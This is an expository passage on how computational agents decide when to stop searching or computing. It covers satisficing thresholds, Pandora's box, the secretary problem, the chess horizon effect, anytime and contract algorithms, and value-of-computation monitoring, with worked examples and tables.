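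The threshold saves only one look on average compared with the fixed budget of six. It does better mainly because the agent uses its looks where they help. When the best option so far is 0.5, another look improves the result by 0.125 on average, six times the cost of a look. When the best option is 0.9, the average improvement is only 0.005. An agent with a fixed budget takes six looks in both cases. An agent with the threshold stops after one look in a fifth of searches and takes more than ten in about a ninth.

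All this assumes that the designer knows the range of values. Suppose the values actually run from 0 to 0.7. The agent never finds an option worth 0.8, so it examines all 50. The best is worth about 0.69, but the looks subtract 1.00, so the net result is about −0.31. The rule was best for the range the designer assumed, but nothing in it prevents this exhaustive computation. With the right range, the designer would have set the threshold at about 0.53, and the net result would also have been about 0.53.

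The table shows the average net result of several rules when the designer is right about the range and when values go no higher than 0.7.

| Rule | Values from 0 to 1 | Values from 0 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Examine all 50 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Examine six | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Stop at 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.31 |
| Stop at 0.8 or after ten looks | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Start at 0.8, lower the standard by 0.1 after every five looks | 0.79 | 0.43 |
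| Stop at 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Capping the search at ten looks lowers the payoff by less than 0.01 if the designer is right about the range and raises it by 0.75 if the designer is wrong. Simon's falling aspiration level, which lets the agent take its best option so far if that already meets the lowered standard, does almost as well. I would not read much into the small difference, which depends on the particular numbers. Unless the designer is very sure of the range, some kind of cap seems worth adding. An agent allowed to revise its own threshold might also notice that no option has come near 0.8.

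Mistakes in the other direction are harder to spot. If values run from 0 to 2, the agent accepts the first option worth at least 0.8 and nets about 1.37 on average. The right threshold, about 1.72, would net about 0.35 more. But the search ends quickly with a better result than the designer expected, so the designer has little reason to check the threshold.

### Options that differ in advance

The courier often knows something about a route before computing it in detail. A route through side streets might be reliably mediocre, while one across a bridge might be either excellent or blocked. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives the best rule for such cases. In his model, each option is a closed box with its own opening cost, delay and distribution of possible rewards. The searcher can open as many boxes as she likes but keeps only one reward.

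Weitzman proved that the searcher can solve this using a reservation value for each box, which depends only on that box. She opens the box with the highest reservation value, then the next highest, and stops when her best reward exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. She doesn't have to work out what to do for every possible set of unopened boxes (about 10¹⁵ sets for 50 boxes) and every possible best reward so far.

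The resulting order can put an option with a lower expected value first. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period to develop, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. With interest at 10 per cent a period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. Alpha is cheaper, quicker, safer and better on average, but the company should start with omega. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

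If omega succeeds, the company can stop without paying for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. The reservation values, about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha, reflect this. They don't depend on how bad a box's worse outcomes are, because the reason to open a box now is the chance of finding something good enough to end the search. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a similar example in which a searcher who opens the apparently better box should go on to open the other one whatever she finds, so she gains nothing by starting there.

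Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on his assumptions. The searcher must know the costs and distributions, can't abandon a box halfway through, and opens only one box at a time. Opening one box must also tell her nothing about the others. That last assumption doesn't suit the courier, since if one route is slow because of a crowded bridge, other routes across the bridge are probably slow too. In the example with 50 options, twenty values in a row below 0.7 would be strong evidence that the designer had the range wrong, but a threshold calculated in advance would stay the same.

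### The secretary problem

Sometimes the designer doesn't know what a good value would look like, as in the *secretary problem*. An employer interviews n applicants in random order. After each interview, she knows only how the applicant ranks against the earlier ones, and she must immediately hire or reject that applicant, with no chance to change her mind. She succeeds only if she hires the best of all n applicants.

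The best approach is to let the first r applicants go, however good they are, and then hire the first one who is better than all of them. This works if the best applicant comes in some later position k and nobody between r and k tempts the employer first. Nobody will if the best of the first k − 1 applicants was among the r she let go, which has probability r/(k − 1). The best applicant is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, so the chance of success is

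P = (r/n) · [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)].

When n is large and x is the fraction of applicants she lets go, her chance of success is close to −x ln x. The maximum is at x = 1/e, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of success there is also 1/e. With 50 applicants, she should let 18 go, and she will hire the best one about 37 per cent of the time. Her chances are almost the same with 5,000 applicants.

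The rule can lead to a poor hire. With probability 18/50, the best applicant is among those she lets go, and she then has to hire whoever comes last. An employer who cared about getting someone good, and not only the best, would use a different rule.

People sometimes offer the 37 per cent rule as general advice for finding a flat or a spouse, but it assumes a known number of options, a random order, no way back to earlier options, no penalty for looking and no credit for second best. An agent that used it in the example above would examine about 37 of the 50 options on average, for a total penalty of 0.73. It could therefore net at most 0.27 on average, even if every option it accepted were perfect. It would also use its first 18 looks to learn what a good option is, which the agent in that example already knows.

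### Rules that always stop

The search with a threshold of 0.8 ended when the agent ran out of options. If the options were endless and their values never exceeded 0.7, the agent would never stop. Economists usually set this possibility aside because it has probability zero under the searcher's own beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong, as in the example.

Bhardwaj and Chatterjee define stopping rules more strictly. Their agent sees an endless sequence of items, one at a time, and its procedure counts as a *stopping rule* only if it reaches a decision after finitely many items on *every* possible sequence. The number of items it needs may vary between sequences. A *bounded stopping rule* always decides within a single fixed limit, such as a thousand items. "Take the first item worth at least 0.8" is neither kind of rule, because a sequence might contain no such item.

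Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that the two requirements are equivalent if there are only finitely many kinds of item and every sequence is possible. Suppose a rule stopped on every sequence but had no overall limit. Then there would be infinitely many sequences with longer and longer stopping times. Since there are only finitely many kinds of item, infinitely many of these sequences must begin with the same one. Infinitely many of those must also share their second item, and so on. The shared items, taken in order, form a sequence. The rule can't have stopped at any point along it, because the rule runs past that point on some other sequence with the same beginning. The rule would therefore run forever on this sequence, which contradicts the assumption.

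Both conditions matter. If items could be any whole number, a rule could read the first number and then examine that many more items. It would always stop, but no single limit would hold for every sequence. If the designer could rule out all sequences without a satisfactory item, waiting for one would always succeed, though perhaps after a very long time.

The theorem implies that, under these conditions, any procedure certain to stop already has a cap, even if nobody wrote one down. The theorem doesn't determine the cap's size. A hidden limit of ten billion items wouldn't help a courier who has parcels to deliver, so it seems better for the designer to choose the cap deliberately.

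Bhardwaj and Chatterjee also show that a very simple machine, with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, can carry out any such rule. No machine can always choose the best item that appears anywhere in the sequence, though that seems more rational, because if the best kind of item hasn't appeared yet, the machine can never be sure that it won't.

Their version of satisficing caps the search at k items. The agent has a ranking of the items and takes the first that meets its standard, or the best of the k it has seen if none does. Suppose it prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, regards b as good enough, and k is two. If it sees c and then d, it settles for c, even if the next item would have been a. If every item meets its standard, it always takes the first. If only a does, it gets the best of the first k items, as it would with a fixed budget.

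Not knowing the distribution can limit how long a search lasts. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee cite a model by the economist Michael Rothschild in which a shopper looks for a low price without knowing how prices are distributed. The best search in that model always ends within a finite number of visits, but a searcher who is certain of the distribution may keep waiting for an offer that never comes.

### Losses just beyond the depth limit

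In a game, a stopping rule can also end a line of thought at the wrong point. A chess program that stops at a set depth, as Shannon proposed, usually evaluates the position by adding up the values of the pieces, conventionally 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen. Hall, in *Ethics for Machines*, describes how early programs would take a pawn with the queen without detecting that the opponent could capture the queen on the next move. If the search ends just after the queen takes the pawn, the program counts a gain of 1, but the opponent's reply turns it into a net loss of 8.

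This is the *horizon effect*, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner named in 1973. It can also make a program throw pieces away. Suppose a program's search shows that it will lose a trapped bishop. If it first offers a pawn that the opponent has to capture, the loss of the bishop moves past the end of the search. The search then counts a loss of one point instead of three, so the program gives up the pawn. But the bishop is still trapped, so the program will lose it as well as the pawn, and it may offer another pawn on the next turn to delay the loss again.

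Searching deeper pushes the horizon back but doesn't remove it. The error comes from counting pieces in the middle of an exchange, when the count is about to change. Shannon warned in 1950 that such estimates make sense only in fairly settled positions.

*Quiescence search* puts this warning into practice. When the program reaches its depth limit, it checks whether the position is quiet. If it is, the program estimates who stands better. If captures are available, the program follows only those moves until they run out before making its estimate. Because a player may decline to capture, it also considers leaving the position as it is. In the queen and pawn example, it would examine the recapture and detect the trap.

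The extra search stays manageable because it leaves out most legal moves and because every capture removes a piece from the board. Some designers also include checks, which threaten the king. Checks can go on much longer than captures, so they usually need their own limit.

Quiescence search makes the stopping point depend on the position. The designer doesn't know in advance how far the program will search, but can still say exactly what will make it stop, so this is a stopping rule and not discretion. The rule works only as well as the designer's definition of a quiet position. A plan that develops slowly, without captures, looks quiet at every step, so the program can miss it until it is too late to prevent.

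Human players learned to exploit this. Against programs that searched only a few moves ahead, they avoided sharp exchanges and built up small advantages, such as a pawn that no enemy pawn could stop from eventually becoming a queen. The program detected the danger only when it came within the depth limit, often too late for a good reply.

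## Anytime algorithms: an answer whenever the computation is stopped

Under the rules in the last section, the agent or its designer decides when to end the search, but events often end it first. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one after it emerges and before it reaches the end. The robot's classifications become more reliable the longer it studies an object, but the time it has depends on the belt's speed and the number of other objects on it. A program that always takes five seconds won't finish in time when the robot has four, and can't use the extra time when the robot has ten.

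Dean and Boddy, who described the robot courier a year later, called programs that avoid this problem *anytime algorithms*. An agent can interrupt one at any moment and get a usable answer, which tends to improve the longer the program runs. The agent can also suspend the program and resume it later with little overhead, which helps if a more urgent object appears on the belt.

Eric Horvitz, a researcher in medical computing at Stanford, developed a similar idea called *flexible computation*. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), he proposed weighing the benefits of more computation against the disadvantages of acting on a partial result. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990) lists the properties he and his colleagues wanted such programs to have. Any amount of computation should produce a useful result, and more computation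 should produce a better one. Slightly less time should make the result only slightly worse, and with enough time the program should reach the ideal answer.

Their *Bounded Conditioning* (1989) describes a program that calculates a lower and an upper bound on a probability and gradually brings them together, so the user doesn't have to wait for an exact figure. Suppose a doctor would treat a patient if the probability of a disease were above 20 per cent. Once the lower bound passes 20 per cent, the doctor can stop the program, even if the upper bound is still 70 per cent.

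### Improving a route step by step

A* is a standard method for finding the quickest route on a map. For each junction it has reached, it adds the travel time so far to an estimate of the time remaining, and it explores next from the junction with the lowest total. If the estimates are never too high, the search ends with the quickest route. If the courier has to leave before the search ends, A* may not have found a complete route.

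An anytime version multiplies the estimates by a number greater than 1, so it favours junctions that seem close to the destination. It usually finds a route sooner, though not always the best one, and then keeps searching.

Suppose the courier can leave the depot by a bridge or through a market. The bridge is 2 minutes away and at least 8 minutes from the destination, while the market is 8 minutes away and at least 3 minutes from the destination. The totals are 10 and 11, so ordinary A* explores the bridge first. If the anytime version doubles the estimates of the remaining time, the totals become 18 and 14, and it explores the market first.

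It finds that the destination is 4 minutes beyond the market, which gives a route of 12 minutes. If the courier has to leave now, it can take this route. No route over the bridge can take less than 10 minutes, so the courier also knows that its route is at most 2 minutes longer than the best one.

If there is time to continue, the program explores the bridge and finds a square 3 minutes beyond it that is at least 5 minutes from the destination. A route through the square might therefore take only 10 minutes, which is better than 12. The program explores the square, finds that the destination is exactly 5 minutes away, and replaces the 12-minute route with the 10-minute one. The search then ends because no unexplored junction could lead to a quicker route.

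Ordinary A* would have found the 10-minute route after exploring only the bridge and the square. The anytime version also explored the market, so it took longer to finish, but it had a route after one step. Other versions start with a large multiplier and gradually reduce it, reusing as much of the earlier search as they can.

### Performance profiles

To decide how long to run an anytime algorithm, a designer needs to know how quickly its answers improve. A *performance profile* gives the expected quality of the answer as a function of computing time. Boddy and Dean's statistics on the courier's planning programs are profiles of this kind. The path planner's profile rises in a straight line until the path is complete and then stays flat. The program that orders the stops starts with any tour and repeatedly exchanges pairs of legs to shorten it. Its profile rises steeply at first and then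 levels off, and the finished tours are on average within 2 per cent of the shortest.

Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, distinguishes three measures of an answer's quality: the probability that it is correct, its closeness to the exact answer, and its level of detail. The conveyor-belt robot's classifications become more likely to be correct, while the courier's tours get closer to the exact answer. A plan that begins as "cross by the bridge" and gradually adds street names becomes more detailed, though it may have been correct from the start.

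With a profile, the designer can calculate when to stop. Suppose the quality of an answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/10), and each second of delay costs 0.02. The net value is

V(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10) − 0.02t.

After t seconds, one more second improves the answer by about e^(−t/10)/10. This gain shrinks over time and reaches 0.02 when e^(−t/10) = 0.2, at t = 10 ln 5, or about 16.1 seconds. The quality is then 0.80, and subtracting 0.32 for the delay leaves a net value of 0.48. If the program runs for 60 seconds, the answer is almost perfect, but subtracting 1.20 for the delay leaves a net value of about −0.20.

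Stopping anywhere between 10 and 23 seconds gives a net value of at least 0.43, so the designer doesn't need to find the exact best moment. But if each second of computation subtracted 0.1 or more from the answer's value, the agent would do best not to start the program.

### Algorithms that need a deadline

Some programs also produce better answers with more time but can't be interrupted. For example, a route planner might use its time limit to decide how detailed a map to use, and have no route until it has worked through that map. Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, called this a *contract algorithm*, because it is guaranteed to produce a result only if it gets the full time agreed in advance. An *interruptible* algorithm can be stopped at any time and still give an answer. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) notes that contract algorithms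 are typically much easier to design and maintain, so it would be convenient to write one and then make it interruptible.

Russell and Zilberstein found a way to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The agent runs the algorithm for 1 second, then starts it again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8 and so on, keeping the result of the longest completed run. If the agent is interrupted, it uses that result.

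The worst time for an interruption is just before a run finishes, because the agent loses all of that run. The table compares the time elapsed at that point with the length of the longest completed run.

| Interruption just before | Longest completed run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 second | 3 |
| 7 seconds | 2 seconds | 3.5 |
| 15 seconds | 4 seconds | 3.75 |
| 31 seconds | 8 seconds | 3.88 |

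In general, a run of 2ⁿ seconds is the longest completed one until 2ⁿ⁺² − 1 seconds have passed, so the elapsed time is always less than four times the length of that run. A machine four times as fast would therefore always have an answer at least as good as one from a contract algorithm on the original machine that was given the deadline at the start. This guarantee starts only when the first run finishes. Before that, the agent has no answer unless the designer gives it a default.

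Doubling is the best rate of growth. If each run is a times as long as the one before, the ratio can come arbitrarily close to a²/(a − 1), which is 4 when a is 2 and 4.5 when a is 1.5 or 3. Zilberstein and colleagues (1999) showed in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* how to put contracts in the best order. On a single processor, no sequence of lengths can guarantee a ratio below 4.

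A short argument shows why. Let Sₙ be the time that has passed when run n finishes, and let gₙ = Sₙ₊₁/Sₙ be the factor by which this time grows during the next run. Run n takes Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁, which equals Sₙ(1 − 1/gₙ₋₁). If the ratio is never to exceed r, then Sₙ₊₁ can be at most r times the length of run n, so

gₙ ≤ r(1 − 1/gₙ₋₁).

For any positive g, 1 − 1/g is at most g/4, because (g − 2)² can't be negative, so gₙ ≤ (r/4)gₙ₋₁. If r were less than 4, the growth factor would shrink by at least a fixed proportion with every run and eventually fall below 1. The total elapsed time would then decrease, which is impossible, so r must be at least 4. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), doubling schedules are also the only ones that achieve 4, under very mild assumptions.

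The factor of 4 applies to time, and the loss of quality may be larger or smaller. Suppose the contract algorithm has the profile used above. If the interruption comes just before 31 seconds, the agent has the result of an 8-second run, with a quality of 0.55. An algorithm given the deadline in advance would have reached 0.95. If the interruption comes just before 127 seconds, the agent has the result of a 32-second run, with a quality of 0.96, and giving the algorithm the deadline in advance would have added only 0.04.

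### Using a predicted deadline

Agents often know roughly when they will have to act. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, give the example of a medical diagnosis program that doctors are likely to consult just before an operation. If the operation is an hour away, the program can adjust its doubling schedule so that a run finishes then. Runs of 30 minutes, 15 minutes, 7.5 minutes and so on add up to an hour, so the longest completed run takes half the available time. The ratio is 2 if the prediction is correct, and no worse than 4 if it is completely wrong.

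But a slight error can remove the whole benefit. If the doctors come a minute early, the 30-minute run is unfinished and the program must use the result of the 15-minute run, for a ratio of 3.9. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore suggest aiming for a somewhat earlier time. A program that aims for 54 minutes completes a 27-minute run. The ratio is then 2.2 if the doctors come on time, and the run is still finished if they come up to six minutes early.

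A designer who trusts the prediction can also accept a weaker guarantee to get a better result when the prediction is right. If each run is three times as long as the one before, the program can complete a 40-minute run within the hour, for a ratio of 1.5, but the worst-case ratio rises to 4.5.

*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) considers vaguer predictions while keeping the guarantee of 4. If the program has a list of k possible times and one of them is right, the best ratio it can guarantee is 2^(2 − 1/k). This is 2 for one time and about 2.8 for two, and it approaches 4 as the list grows. If the program instead has a probability for each possible time, it can achieve a ratio of about 2.77 between the average time available and the average length of the longest completed contract. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding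 in Stochastic Settings* (2025) extends the method to predictions that improve while the program is running. When the program completes a contract, it can use a new, later prediction to recalculate the rest of its schedule.

### Dividing time between several computations

An agent with several things to think about has to decide how long to spend on each, a problem called *deliberation scheduling*. Suppose the conveyor-belt robot has two objects to classify, one that will reach the end of the belt in 10 seconds and another in 14. The quality of each classification is 1 − e^(−t/5), where t is the time the robot spends on that object.

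Dean and Boddy work backwards from the last deadline. The final 4 seconds can only go to the second object, so they assign those first. They then divide the first 10 seconds by giving each small slice to the object that would gain more from it, counting the 4 seconds already assigned. The first object gets 7 of the 10 seconds and the second gets 3, so the robot spends 7 seconds on each, and the two qualities add up to 1.51. If the robot instead worked forwards from the beginning, giving each moment to whichever object would benefit more, it would split the first 10 seconds equally and spend the last 4 on the second object. The totals would be 5 and 9 seconds, and the qualities would add up to 1.47.

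This procedure comes arbitrarily close to the best possible schedule as the slices get smaller, if every profile has diminishing returns. Dean and Boddy also assume that switching between objects takes no time, that the best response to one object doesn't depend on the response to another, and that the scheduling itself takes negligible time. The last assumption is reasonable when there are only a few objects.

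The courier's computations are harder to separate, because the paths it needs depend on the order of its stops. Boddy and Dean first schedule the path planning for a fixed tour, again working backwards from the last leg. They then let the robot spend some time improving the tour before it plans any paths. They also consider limited alternation between improving the tour and planning paths, but unrestricted alternation would give the scheduler exponentially many possibilities to compare.

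In other systems, one program's output is another's input. For example, a repair system might diagnose a fault and then choose a treatment. Zilberstein gives the two programs the profiles 1 − e^(−λ₁t) and 1 − e^(−λ₂t), where a larger λ means faster improvement, and takes the quality of the whole to be the sum of the two. The best division is the one at which another moment would help both programs equally. If the total time is t, the first program should get

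x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t)/(λ₁ + λ₂).

Suppose λ₁ is 0.5, λ₂ is 0.1 and the system has 10 seconds. The diagnosis should then take about 4.3 seconds and the choice of treatment about 5.7. If the system has less than 3.2 seconds, the formula gives a negative time for the choice of treatment, so the diagnosis should take all the available time.

Adding the qualities simplifies the mathematics but isn't very realistic for a repair system, since a diagnosis is of little use without a treatment. If the qualities multiply instead, the best division of the 10 seconds is about 3.5 and 6.5, and both programs get some time however short the total. Zilberstein handles such dependence more generally with *conditional* profiles, in which output quality depends on input quality as well as time.

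Finding the best way to divide time among many programs is hard. Zilberstein proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the running time of any known method that solves every case can grow explosively with the size of the system. An efficient method exists for systems in which no result feeds into two different parts, better inputs always lead to better outputs, and each program has only a few inputs. The designer can also do this work before the system runs, when no one is waiting for an answer.

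### Planning before and during action

A robot may not know whether its deadline is fixed, or whether it will have another chance to plan. *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making* (Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, 1993) considers several possibilities for a robot finding its way through a building. The robot's movements sometimes fail, so it needs a *policy* rather than a single path. Here, a policy gives an action for every place the robot might be and every direction it might face there.

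Computing the best policy for the whole building would take too long, so the planner starts with a small set of states, such as those along one path to the destination, and uses simple reflexes everywhere else. It alternates between adding states and improving the policy for the states it has. Each round of improvement takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, so doubling the set makes a round take about eight times as long.

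Dean and colleagues describe four models in which the robot plans once and then acts. In the first, it knows its deadline. In the second, it has unlimited time but loses a fixed amount for every second of delay. In the other two, a signal to start moving comes at a random time, which is either equally likely to be any moment in a known interval or most likely to be near an expected time. The researchers tested only the first model. They thought the second would be a simple extension, and left the other two for later. In two further models, the robot continues to plan while it moves. It replans either only when it leaves the states it has planned for, or at regular intervals for the states it expects to reach soon.

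They compared three ways of planning while a robot moves through a simulated building with 1,422 locations. The first planner computed the best policy for the whole building before giving it to the robot. With this exhaustive planner, the robot took an average of 246 steps to reach its destination. The second worked on the same complete problem but gave the robot an improved policy after every round, which reduced the average to 87. The third planned for a limited set of states and used records of earlier runs to choose how to spend its time, and the robot averaged 71 steps.

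Most of the improvement in this test therefore came from letting the robot act on unfinished policies. The more elaborate scheduling helped less, and part of its advantage may have come from considering fewer states. The comparison used only 25 pairs of starting points and destinations, all fairly close together, and the program still had bugs. But Dean and colleagues chose a small building so that they could compute the best policy for comparison, and in a much larger one the first two planners would be impractical.

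### Where anytime algorithms fail

Some computations have no useful intermediate results. The bettor who needs a remote digit of π may learn nothing about it until the calculation ends. Dean and Boddy call this *one-shot improvement*. A one-shot program can work well if the available time hardly varies, because the designer can choose a program that fits. If the time varies a lot, the agent may repeatedly stop just before the answer appears. Slice-by-slice scheduling also fails, because the first slice seems to achieve nothing, so the scheduler may never start the computation. Converting a one-shot program with the doubling schedule doesn't help either, since every run that is too short returns nothing.

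More computing can also make an answer worse. A route planner avoids this by keeping the shortest route it has found, but that works only if it can compare routes correctly. The robot in the building can't easily compare policies correctly, because calculating a policy's true value would require it to consider all the states it has left out. Dean and colleagues therefore expect new policies to be better on average, but can't guarantee that any particular one will be.

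A wrong profile leads to the wrong stopping time, even if the algorithm works perfectly. Suppose a designer tells an agent to stop after 16.1 seconds, as in the earlier calculation, but on its actual problems the program improves five times as fast. The agent gets a net value of 0.68, when it could have had 0.83 by stopping after about 6.4 seconds. Boddy and Dean measured their profiles on random maps with a fixed density of obstacles, and the same figures might mislead in a more crowded district. Even an accurate profile is only an average. On a particular problem, the program may find an excellent answer after three seconds and then run for thirteen more without improving it, or it may be about to make a large improvement when the time runs out.

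An anytime algorithm can be stopped at any moment, but something else has to determine when. If nothing interrupts the anytime route planner, it runs until it has proved its route is the best, which may take longer than ordinary A*. The designer can set a stopping time from the profile, or the agent can monitor how its answer is actually improving and decide whether to continue.

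## Estimating whether more computation is worth its cost

To decide whether to continue, an agent has to compare what more computing might gain with what it would lose by waiting. Computer scientists call the difference the *value of computation*. If a is the action the agent would take now, and a′ is the action it would take after a further computation, then

value of computation = E[U(a′)] − E[U(a)] − cost.

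Here U is utility, and E is the average over the computation's possible results. The agent should keep computing if the value is positive and act if it isn't.

Suppose the courier expects a route through the market to take 20 minutes and a route over the bridge to take 22. Half a minute of computing would reveal whether the bridge route takes 16 minutes or 28, which are equally likely. The courier would switch to the bridge and save 4 minutes if it takes 16, and would stay with the market route if it takes 28. The computation saves 2 minutes on average and takes half a minute, so its net value is 1.5 minutes. If the two possibilities were 21 and 23 minutes, the courier would choose the market either way, and the computation would waste half a minute.

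The definition adapts Ronald Howard's *information value theory* from the 1960s, which deals with how much a decision-maker gains by reducing uncertainty. In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), the information comes from the agent's own thinking rather than from outside.

Horvitz used the value of computation to control probabilistic inference in urgent decisions. For the doctor in the last section, a more exact probability is worth computing only if it might fall on the other side of the 20 per cent threshold. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to search in 1991. If a chess program's best move scores 3 points more than any other, for example, the program gains nothing by examining a line of play that could change one score by at most 1 point.

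The value of more computation is easy to define but hard to compute. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024), a paper on robot planning, describes its approximation as a research topic in its own right.

### Looking one step ahead

The benefit of a computation is hard to calculate because it depends on what the agent does afterwards. After one more second of planning, the courier might leave or keep planning. An exact value has to account for all these later decisions. Horvitz, and Russell and Wefald, simplified the calculation by assuming that the agent would act immediately after the next step of computation. Researchers call such an estimate *myopic*.

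A myopic agent may stop too soon. Suppose a computation has two steps, each costing 0.1. The first achieves nothing by itself, but the two together improve the result by 0.5. Before the first step, the one-step estimate is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the agent stops at once. It would have gained 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by taking both steps.

An agent may also choose the wrong computation. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) describe a robot facing a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess about how to cross destroys the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain how to cross.

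In the example, if the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building. A yes proves that the gap is a staircase, and if the gap is a staircase, the answer is yes half the time, so the test is worth 1/3 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/3. Dropping a small object and listening for it to land is worth nothing by itself, because a sound rules out only the canyon and silence rules out only the staircase, leaving two possibilities in either case.

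With time for two tests, however, the robot should start by dropping the object. If it hears a sound, it then checks whether it is in a building. If it hears nothing, it tries to walk round the gap. Success would prove that the gap is a hole rather than a canyon. This plan is worth 5/12, while no plan that starts with the building test is worth more than 1/3. The same mathematics applies when the tests are computations, such as different ways of analysing a camera image.

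*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) gives conditions under which the one-step test is as good as any other. The test must take negligible time, and once its estimate falls to zero or below, the estimate must stay there. The second condition holds if improvements tend to get smaller as the answer gets better, and each second of delay reduces the answer's value by at least as much as the one before. The earlier search through 50 indistinguishable options satisfied these conditions, which is why the reservation value only had to allow for one more look.

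Not every anytime algorithm satisfies them. Horvitz's program for bounding a probability could take several steps with little expected improvement before one with substantial expected improvement. He suggested looking further ahead in such cases.

### Stopping as a series of decisions

Hansen and Zilberstein look ahead to the last moment the program could still be running. They divide time into steps and answer quality into levels. From many earlier runs, the designer compiles a table of Pr(q′ | q, Δt), the probability that an answer of quality q will have quality q′ after the program runs for a further Δt. The table lets the agent revise its forecast based on how the current run is going, whereas an ordinary performance profile predicts quality from running time alone.

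Let U(q, t) be the utility of acting at time t on an answer of quality q, after subtracting the cost of the delay. If the agent decides well from then on, its position is worth

V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) · V(q′, t + Δt) }.

The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of continuing for one more step. V appears on both sides, but on the right it always refers to a later time. The designer can therefore start from the final moment, when the agent has to stop, and work backwards, as Simon did with the offers for a house. This method is called *dynamic programming*.

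In the two-step example, the position after both steps is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Stopping is worth −0.1 after one step and 0 at the start, both less than 0.3, so the agent should continue at each point.

This works only if the table distinguishes the start from the moment after the first step. Quality is zero at both points, so a table that predicts improvement from quality alone would give the same prediction for each. Hansen and Zilberstein allow the table to include other features of the computation but claim that quality is usually enough.

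With m levels of quality and n time steps, the calculation takes about m²n operations, or 40,000 for 20 levels and 100 steps. The designer does this in advance, so during operation the agent only looks up the decision for the current time and quality in a table. By the test proposed at the beginning, this is a stopping rule and not discretion, because the designer could print the whole table before the task begins, even without knowing which entry will end a particular run.

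### When to check progress

Looking up a decision takes almost no time, but measuring the quality of the current answer may take much longer. A delivery tour of 260 kilometres is nearly optimal if the shortest possible tour is 250, but poor if it is 100. The agent doesn't know the shortest length until it has solved the problem, so it may have to compute an estimate.

Hansen and Zilberstein therefore plan the checks as well as the stopping time. At each check, the agent's table specifies how much longer to run the program, and whether to check again at the end of that time or simply act. If each check costs C, the equation becomes

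V(q, t) = max over Δt of { Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) · U(q′, t + Δt), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) · V(q′, t + Δt) − C }.

Suppose a route planner has no answer at first, and after one second has an answer of quality 0.4 or 0.1, with equal probability. Another second raises an answer of 0.4 to 0.8, its maximum, but an answer of 0.1 never improves. Each second of computation subtracts 0.1 from the answer's value. If the agent runs the planner for two seconds without checking the answer after the first, the average quality is 0.45 and the average net value is 0.25.

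If the agent checks after one second, it can stop in the bad case, for a net value of 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and continue in the good case, for a net value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average is 0.30 before subtracting the cost of the check, so the agent should check if this costs less than 0.05 and otherwise run for two seconds without checking.

The designer needs a table of probabilities before making any of these calculations. *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992) had already shown that an agent without such a table can learn from experience when to monitor a task. The agent uses *temporal-difference learning*, which adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it.

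### Predicting from the current run

Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, object to stored profiles altogether. To compile one, a designer often has to run the program to completion on more than a thousand problems, which may take days or weeks, and has to repeat this after changing the program. The profile describes an average problem on a particular computer, but the agent may face different problems on a busier machine.

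Their method uses only data from the current run. About ten times a second, the agent records the quality of its answer, fits a curve to all the measurements so far, and extends the curve to project future quality. A one-step version keeps computing if the projected utility at the next check is higher than the utility of acting now. A longer-range version keeps computing if the projected utility at any later check is higher.

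Svegliato and colleagues compared both versions with a one-step test and with Hansen and Zilberstein's full plan, both of which use a stored profile. In one set of problems, which resembled the courier's, a program gradually shortened a tour of 50 to 90 stops. The table shows the average percentage of utility lost over 50 problems of each size.

| Method | 50 stops | 70 stops | 90 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
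| One step ahead, stored profile | 33.8 | 54.4 | 55.6 |
| One step ahead, current run | 14.3 | 29.2 | 37.4 |
| Full plan, stored profile | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Longer-range prediction, current run | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Looking only one step ahead loses far more than using a stored profile. A tour can go through periods of little or no improvement, so a one-step test may stop the search too soon. Among the methods that looked further ahead, predicting from the current run saved only about 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

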